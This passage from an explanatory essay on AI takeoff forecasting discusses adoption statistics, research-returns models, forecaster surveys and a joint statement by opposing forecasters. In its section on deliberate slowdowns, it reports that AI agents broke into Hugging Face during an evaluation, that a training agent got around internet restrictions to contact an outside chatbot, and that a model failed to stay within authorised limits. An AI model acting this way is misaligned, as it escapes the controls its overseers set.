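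The pass-through might fall if AI kept learning from tasks that a computer can check long after it ran out of useful data on other tasks. Cunningham and his co-authors think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect faster progress in mathematics, games, much of programming and perhaps computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields.

Mathematics already shows some of this unevenness. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI said the others could contain errors. Few businesses had seen a comparable change in their work.

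An AI system working only to improve benchmark scores might still discover how to learn new jobs from a few examples, which would raise broad capabilities quickly. Someone who expects such a discovery can predict a fast impact takeoff from the same narrow progress that leads others to predict a slow one.

### Adoption and output in 2026

By 2026, many businesses used AI but few could point to a large effect. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, the ratio of firms that use AI to firms that don't grows by about 46 per cent a year, three times as fast as the equivalent ratio for electric power in factories did. But the Census counts a firm as using AI even if it does so for only one small task,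 while the electricity figures measure how much of the factories' work electric motors did.

Many people can use a tool without relying on it much. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies a productivity gain of about 25 per cent during the hours when people used AI.

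McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The survey relies on companies' own reports, and few companies can know what their profits would have been without AI.

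Executives reported even less effect from AI in a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 by Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and his co-authors cite. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Their forecasts may be poor, but they are relevant because executives decide how fast their firms change.

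Software developers have adopted AI faster than most workers, so they provide an early test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Amdahl's law offers a rough explanation. If coding had taken 36 per cent of the time needed for each release and nothing else changed, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 per cent, and making it instant would raise them by only 56 per cent. But developers may also have put some of the extra code into larger or better releases, which a count of releases would miss.

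Speeding up one stage can also create work at another. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al.) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain faded within about two months, while their code remained more complex and triggered more automatic warnings. The study covers older models than those of late 2026, which may be better at fixing problems in the code they write.

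This evidence counts against the claim that AI had already removed the barriers in software, where removing them should be easiest. It is weaker evidence about AI that could also review the code, decide what to build and look after the customers. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, call the effect of generative AI on labour productivity uncertain. They point out that some inventions raise productivity growth only until everyone has adopted them, while general-purpose technologies and new methods of invention raise it for much longer. Surveys taken this early can't show which kind AI will be.

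### Deliberate slowdowns

A deliberate pause can end as soon as a company or government changes its mind, while a chip shortage lasts until someone makes more chips. Past trends are therefore little help in predicting how long a pause will last, and a forecast should treat pauses as a separate part. The AI Futures Project's dates leave them out. A forecaster who sees a 30 per cent chance of a two-year pause before a milestone should move the average date for that milestone about seven months later.

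AI companies paused some of their work several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Such short pauses have little effect on a long forecast. If time horizons double every four months, halting all progress for two weeks leaves them about 8 per cent shorter than otherwise.

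OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other tool-based training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Because the pause covered use as well as training, it could also reduce the help OpenAI's researchers get from AI. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

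A few days later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving a finished model delays its effects on the economy without undoing the progress in capability. If a company kept using such a model for its own research, capability could continue to take off while customers saw no change.

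Some industry leaders wanted a wider slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise limits how fast a company can train new models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

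A company that pauses alone can lose ground to its competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. On 30 September, days after OpenAI's latest pause, Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, with access initially restricted.

The US government opposed mandatory limits. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The European Union had already postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, which delayed a possible barrier to adoption. The United States and China agreed in late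 September to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November.

In early October 2026, the slowdown therefore still depended mainly on decisions that each company could reverse. Naam found that success on OpenAI's internal tasks improved slowly between June and October, but the pauses happened during the same months, so part of the slow progress may have been deliberate.

### Slow adoption or the start of fast adoption

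New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly whether the technology eventually takes five years or fifty to spread. Starting from 22 per cent of firms using AI, a straight line through the Census figures reaches 28 per cent after one year and 40 per cent after three, while an S-shaped curve reaches 29 and 47 per cent. It will therefore take some time to tell which path adoption is following, but a jump to 40 per cent within one year would be faster than either.

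The share of working hours in which people use AI would be more informative. A share of 3 per cent would reach 48 per cent in four years if it doubled every year, but only 7 per cent if it rose by one percentage point a year. Statisticians could ask the same workers every few months how long they used AI and what they would have done without it.

Another useful measure is how long each new ability takes to come into regular use. Researchers could record when AI first does a task reliably, such as preparing a tax return, and when a tenth of the people who do that task leave it to AI. A constant delay between the two doesn't change takeoff speed, but a shrinking delay would favour the fast view and a lengthening one would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

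New companies may show the change before old ones, as new factories did with electric motors. If AI is removing the barriers to its own adoption, companies founded around it should produce several times as much per worker as established competitors and take customers from them within a few years. In software, growth in releases and in the time people spend using new programs should also start to catch up with the growth in coding. If established companies remain just as competitive after several generations of better models, the obstacle is probably something AI can't easily replace, such as customers' trust or a licence.

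Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. For this to be a fair test, both sides would have to agree in advance on a list of chores and an acceptable rate of mistakes. Researchers could then give the assistant to a few hundred people, without training them to use it, and count how many still relied on it six months later.

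## Why forecasters who accept the same trends disagree on takeoff

A trial of personal assistants would show how ready AI is for everyday use, but people could accept its result and still expect very different takeoffs. Predicting that AI will transform the world within a year or two of automating its own research means making several separate claims, and today's trends are good evidence for only one of them.

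### Six premises

The case for a fast takeoff can be set out as six premises:

1. **Present trends lead to automated AI research.** Kokotajlo expects them to, while Narayanan and Kapoor think AI that capable could develop only through slow feedback from real use.
2. **Automation greatly increases research effort.** Davidson accepts this, while many of the sceptics Cotra describes on Planned Obsolescence expect AI to make research only modestly faster, or just to stop it slowing down.
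3. **The returns to research, r, are greater than 1.** Davidson and Houlden think this is a little more likely than not, while Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for a company with a fixed stock of chips is well below 1.
4. **No scarce input holds progress back early on.** The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea of strict "speed limits" to AI progress, while people with the slow view that Cotra describes think AI must first automate the physical work of making its own hardware.
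5. **Faster AI research also improves broad abilities.** Kokotajlo and Lifland expect superintelligence within a few years of the automated coder, while Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely to stay narrow.
6. **Broad abilities soon change the world.** Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect advanced AI to spread quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect its economic effects to take decades.

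Trends in compute and time horizons help forecasters judge whether and when AI will automate research. They help much less with the other premises, because most of those concern a period when AI does the research itself, and nobody has data from such a period.

Forecasters' expectations also depend on which premise they reject. Someone who doubts that present methods can automate research has a longer timeline, but may still expect a fast takeoff once better methods arrive. Someone who thinks r is below 1 expects a burst of progress that fades. Someone who rejects only the last premise can expect superintelligence within months of automated research, followed by decades of slow economic change.

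Small differences in confidence compound over six premises. If Ana gives each premise a 95 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, she gets 74 per cent for all six. If Karl gives each one 70 per cent, he gets 12 per cent. They agree that each premise is more likely true than false, but she thinks all six are probably true and he thinks at least one is probably false. As with the ten steps to transformative AGI, the product can underestimate the chance of a fast takeoff, because it could happen by another route, such as a large one-off jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

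### How much depends on r

Suppose Ana and Karl disagree only about r. They agree that AI will take over all of a company's research in January 2030, that the company's stock of chips will stay fixed, and that AI researchers won't duplicate one another's work. They also agree that the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency will take three months.

If the AI researchers also aren't limited by experiment compute, the exponent p in Davidson and Houlden's formula is 1, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

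The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It shows how long it takes to reach ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) and twenty doublings (about a millionfold).

| r | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 19 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 74 months | 41 years |

If Ana thinks r is 2, she expects a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, by November 2030, while Karl, who thinks r is 0.8, does not expect it until 2036. At the recent rate of threefold growth a year, ten doublings would take about 76 months, so on Karl's view full automation without new chips would do little more than maintain the old pace.

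The number of doublings between automated research and superintelligence is also unknown. This hardly affects Ana's forecast, because the second ten doublings would take only nine days if nothing else slowed progress. For Karl, they would take 35 years. In practice the company would buy more chips long before his 41 years were up, so on his assumptions progress would again depend on hardware.

Ana and Karl could in principle find out quickly who was right. The second doubling would take about 65 days if r were 2 and 109 days if it were 0.8. But estimates of the current rate of efficiency growth range from threefold to tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 to 7.6 months. Researchers would have to measure efficiency much more precisely to tell the two cases apart after one or two doublings.

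Duplicated work makes r less important. With p at 0.3, ten doublings take 26 months when r is 1.2 and 38 months when it is 0.8, instead of 19 and 74. So two people who also agree about r can still disagree about how long takeoff will take because they expect different amounts of duplication.

### Several models that fit the same past

Studying past trends more closely may not settle such questions, because models that make very different predictions can fit the same history. For example, the production function from earlier has two inputs, research labour and experiment compute, with equal weight on each. If both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution. So if a company has always expanded its staff and compute at the same rate, its history fits every value of σ perfectly.

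The models differ most when labour is abundant but there are no new chips. No real company has been in that situation, although companies haven't expanded staff and compute at exactly the same rate.

The choice of model can move a forecast by years, even when the same person makes it. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland's April 2025 model based on time horizons gave a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder, with an 80 per cent interval from 2025 to 2039. His updated version in May gave a median of 2029 and an interval from 2026 to 2052. The trend can hardly have changed much in a month, so most of the difference presumably came from the model.

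Forecasters also have to decide which trend to follow. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one participant examined an estimate that events were moving at 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. AI companies' revenue was at 80 per cent of the scenario's prediction, but the uplift from AI was at only 17 per cent. The participant argued that the overall figure mostly reflected benchmark scores, data centre construction and similar indicators, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. The scenario is running slightly late if judged by revenue, but a forecaster who relies on uplift would conclude that its central mechanism has barely started.

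### Looking for the cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's overall forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute has run several studies to find the cruxes in disagreements about AI. People may disagree because they use words differently, expect different events in the next few years, or have different expectations about the long run.

*Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes a small pilot survey that METR ran with the institute. They asked eight experts, who had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who had excellent records in general forecasting competitions, to estimate the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among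 the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

The participants then imagined that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose to 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' to 18 per cent, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing this happen would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

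Almost all the movement came from the superforecasters. The experts may have changed so little because they already expected AI to succeed at such projects. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of a result can't change their mind much when it happens. The superforecasters must have been less sure. If their medians behaved like one person's forecasts, they gave this result at most about a 44 per cent chance, because 44 per cent of 18 is already 8. On this reading, the two groups disagreed mainly about how good AI would soon be at research, and much less about what would follow. But with so few participants, one or two different answers could change the pattern, and METR warns that some of the medians are fragile.

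Other hypothetical results did less to bring the groups together. Success at the day-long research tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark hardly changed anyone's forecast, since many participants already expected it by 2027. The experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

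The disagreement about effects on society was far larger. Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in one year and a disaster as bad as COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. When they imagined a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the experts' estimates remained far higher.

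Differing definitions explain some of this disagreement. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. But many superforecasters also doubted that AGI would cause such events, because they expected physical and technical barriers and human intervention to prevent them. These doubts concern the last of the six premises, and no result about AI research in the survey did much to remove them.

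*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a longer attempt to resolve a disagreement. In 2023 they brought together 11 people who were very concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

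The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their estimates. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

Near-term facts also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer in 2030 should close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. The near-term economic effects of AI and many measures of its progress were even weaker cruxes.

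Although the study was about catastrophe, two of its results come close to a takeoff forecast. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. But the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The typical sceptic therefore seems to have expected at least 350 years between the two milestones. Rosenberg and his colleagues say that explaining this interval needs more research.

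The study connects the disagreement to more general beliefs. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did when humans spread. That group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, like the six premises above, more than the sceptics did. A commenter suggested that this difference may not reflect temperament, because people who predict a break with the past need an argument for it, while those who expect continuity can point to history.

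The study can't show how common such deep disagreements are, because the researchers chose participants who already disagreed strongly. A decisive question is also less likely to exist between people who disagree this strongly. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if there were one, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for better questions by individually interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They used the interviews to write 75 questions with clear criteria for an answer, and eight forecasters with strong track records rated how informative each was. A question scored badly if a forecaster was already nearly sure of the answer, even if an unexpected answer would have changed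 their mind completely.

Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites, but they were still not very informative. One of the best was whether AI systems would cause large-scale loss of rights or access by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's people for more than a year. Its answer was 3.6 per cent as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The figure for a question about revenue from deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was 1.7 per cent.

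The experts preferred questions about advanced abilities and about whether developers had succeeded in making AI do what people intend, while the superforecasters preferred questions about actual harm. A breakthrough in AI research might therefore persuade the experts while the superforecasters waited for visible effects. Like the adversarial collaboration, the project measured what would change people's minds about extinction. Nobody has yet run an equally thorough search for cruxes about takeoff speed.

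The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a much larger panel every month. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

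The two groups' dates are close, so specialising in AI explains little of the disagreement here. But each person's own uncertainty was large. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions came from differences between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, and would remain even if the experts agreed with one another.

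Panel members may agree on the trends less than they appear to. When the survey began in April 2026, the longest 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with the long-run trend. But the same group's median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so the experts either were predicting that the trend would slow sharply or hadn't checked their two answers against each other. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028. In May, METR published a result of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

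The panel's experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks before. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter noted that earlier models had already solved three between them.

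People can also give the same number for opposite reasons. In that survey, some participants thought high company valuations and rapid data centre construction were signs of a bubble, while others with similar forecasts expected AI agents to raise revenue enormously. A fall in valuations would support the first group's view and give the second group reason to reconsider.

### How much is about definitions

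None of these studies calculated what share of the disagreement comes from definitions. Sarma and colleagues judge that definitions explain some but not all of it. They report that the framing of a survey question can move the median by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

Forecasters who define AGI as a weaker system will date it earlier, so their takeoff to superintelligence looks longer even if they agree with everyone else about when superintelligence will arrive. Cotra thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder kind of AI in mind. To measure this effect, a survey could give every participant the same list of milestones, described by what AI can do, and ask for a date for each one. The gaps between the dates would then be comparable across participants.

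The pilot study and the adversarial collaboration suggest that agreeing on terms wouldn't be enough to resolve the disagreement. Evidence from the next few years could settle much of the argument about whether AI speeds up research, but forecasters would still disagree about how a large acceleration would affect the world.

### What opponents agree on

The two best-known opposing accounts of takeoff are *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. In July 2025, some of their writers attended a two-day workshop and looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. They found none, and then wrote a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen represented the first account, and Narayanan and Kapoor the second.

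Much of the statement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do almost everything they can, faster and more cheaply.

| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028? | Yes | Yes |
| Might AI still fail at chores such as booking a flight at the end of 2029? | Yes | Yes |
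| Will strong AGI arrive before 2029? | Probably not | Probably not |
| Would strong AGI in the next decade be a normal technology? | No | No |
| How soon will AI do everyday chores reliably? | Probably within ten years | Probably much later |
| What happens if AI companies try to automate their own research? | Rapid gains in ability | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, may hold progress back |

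They also agree that partly automated research would speed up progress, but not dramatically, because the remaining work would become the bottleneck. Their disagreement about takeoff therefore concerns what happens once AI can do nearly all of the research. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory by enlarging language models. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

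The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the statement often says only that something is possible or wouldn't be surprising. Two people can both call an event possible even if one gives it a 10 per cent chance and the other 80 per cent. One of the statement's more definite predictions is that AI won't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction has already failed if OpenAI's model produced its 722 mathematics manuscripts without much human help, and if mathematics counts as science.

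Shared predictions also make the dispute harder to settle. If both sides expect benchmarks to saturate while AI remains unreliable at everyday chores, neither has to change its view when that happens. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the two positions as worldviews and argue that it is hard to understand one while committed to the other. Even so, the two groups said they were working together on measures that could show which future is approaching. They also agreed that secretly accelerating AI research would be dangerous, and that the public should learn about AI's abilities quickly.

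### Data inside the laboratories

AI companies hold most of the evidence that could test the middle premises, and only they can run the largest experiments described earlier. Outsiders mostly see finished models, which combine the effects of labour, compute and better algorithms.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND call companies' internal productivity measures and records of code changes some of the most informative data on AI's role in research. They note that much of the public evidence comes from staff whose employers benefit from emphasising how much AI contributes. A company may hesitate to share its figures on its own, because that could help competitors or attract regulators. They suggest that a trusted group of companies and independent evaluators could share the data instead.

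Sarma and colleagues warn that more automation isn't necessarily a sign of takeoff, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a company may have to automate more of its research every year just to keep progress at its old pace. To recognize a takeoff, outsiders would need to know how much research AI was doing, how fast progress was, and how quickly staff and compute were growing, all over the same period.

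Access to these figures wouldn't produce agreement by itself. According to the RAND review, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. The review doesn't give numbers for this, and language models wrote most of its first draft under human direction and review, so this claim is better treated as an informed judgement than as a measurement. But such differences would be expected if the main disagreement is about what happens after full automation, which no company's records can show yet.
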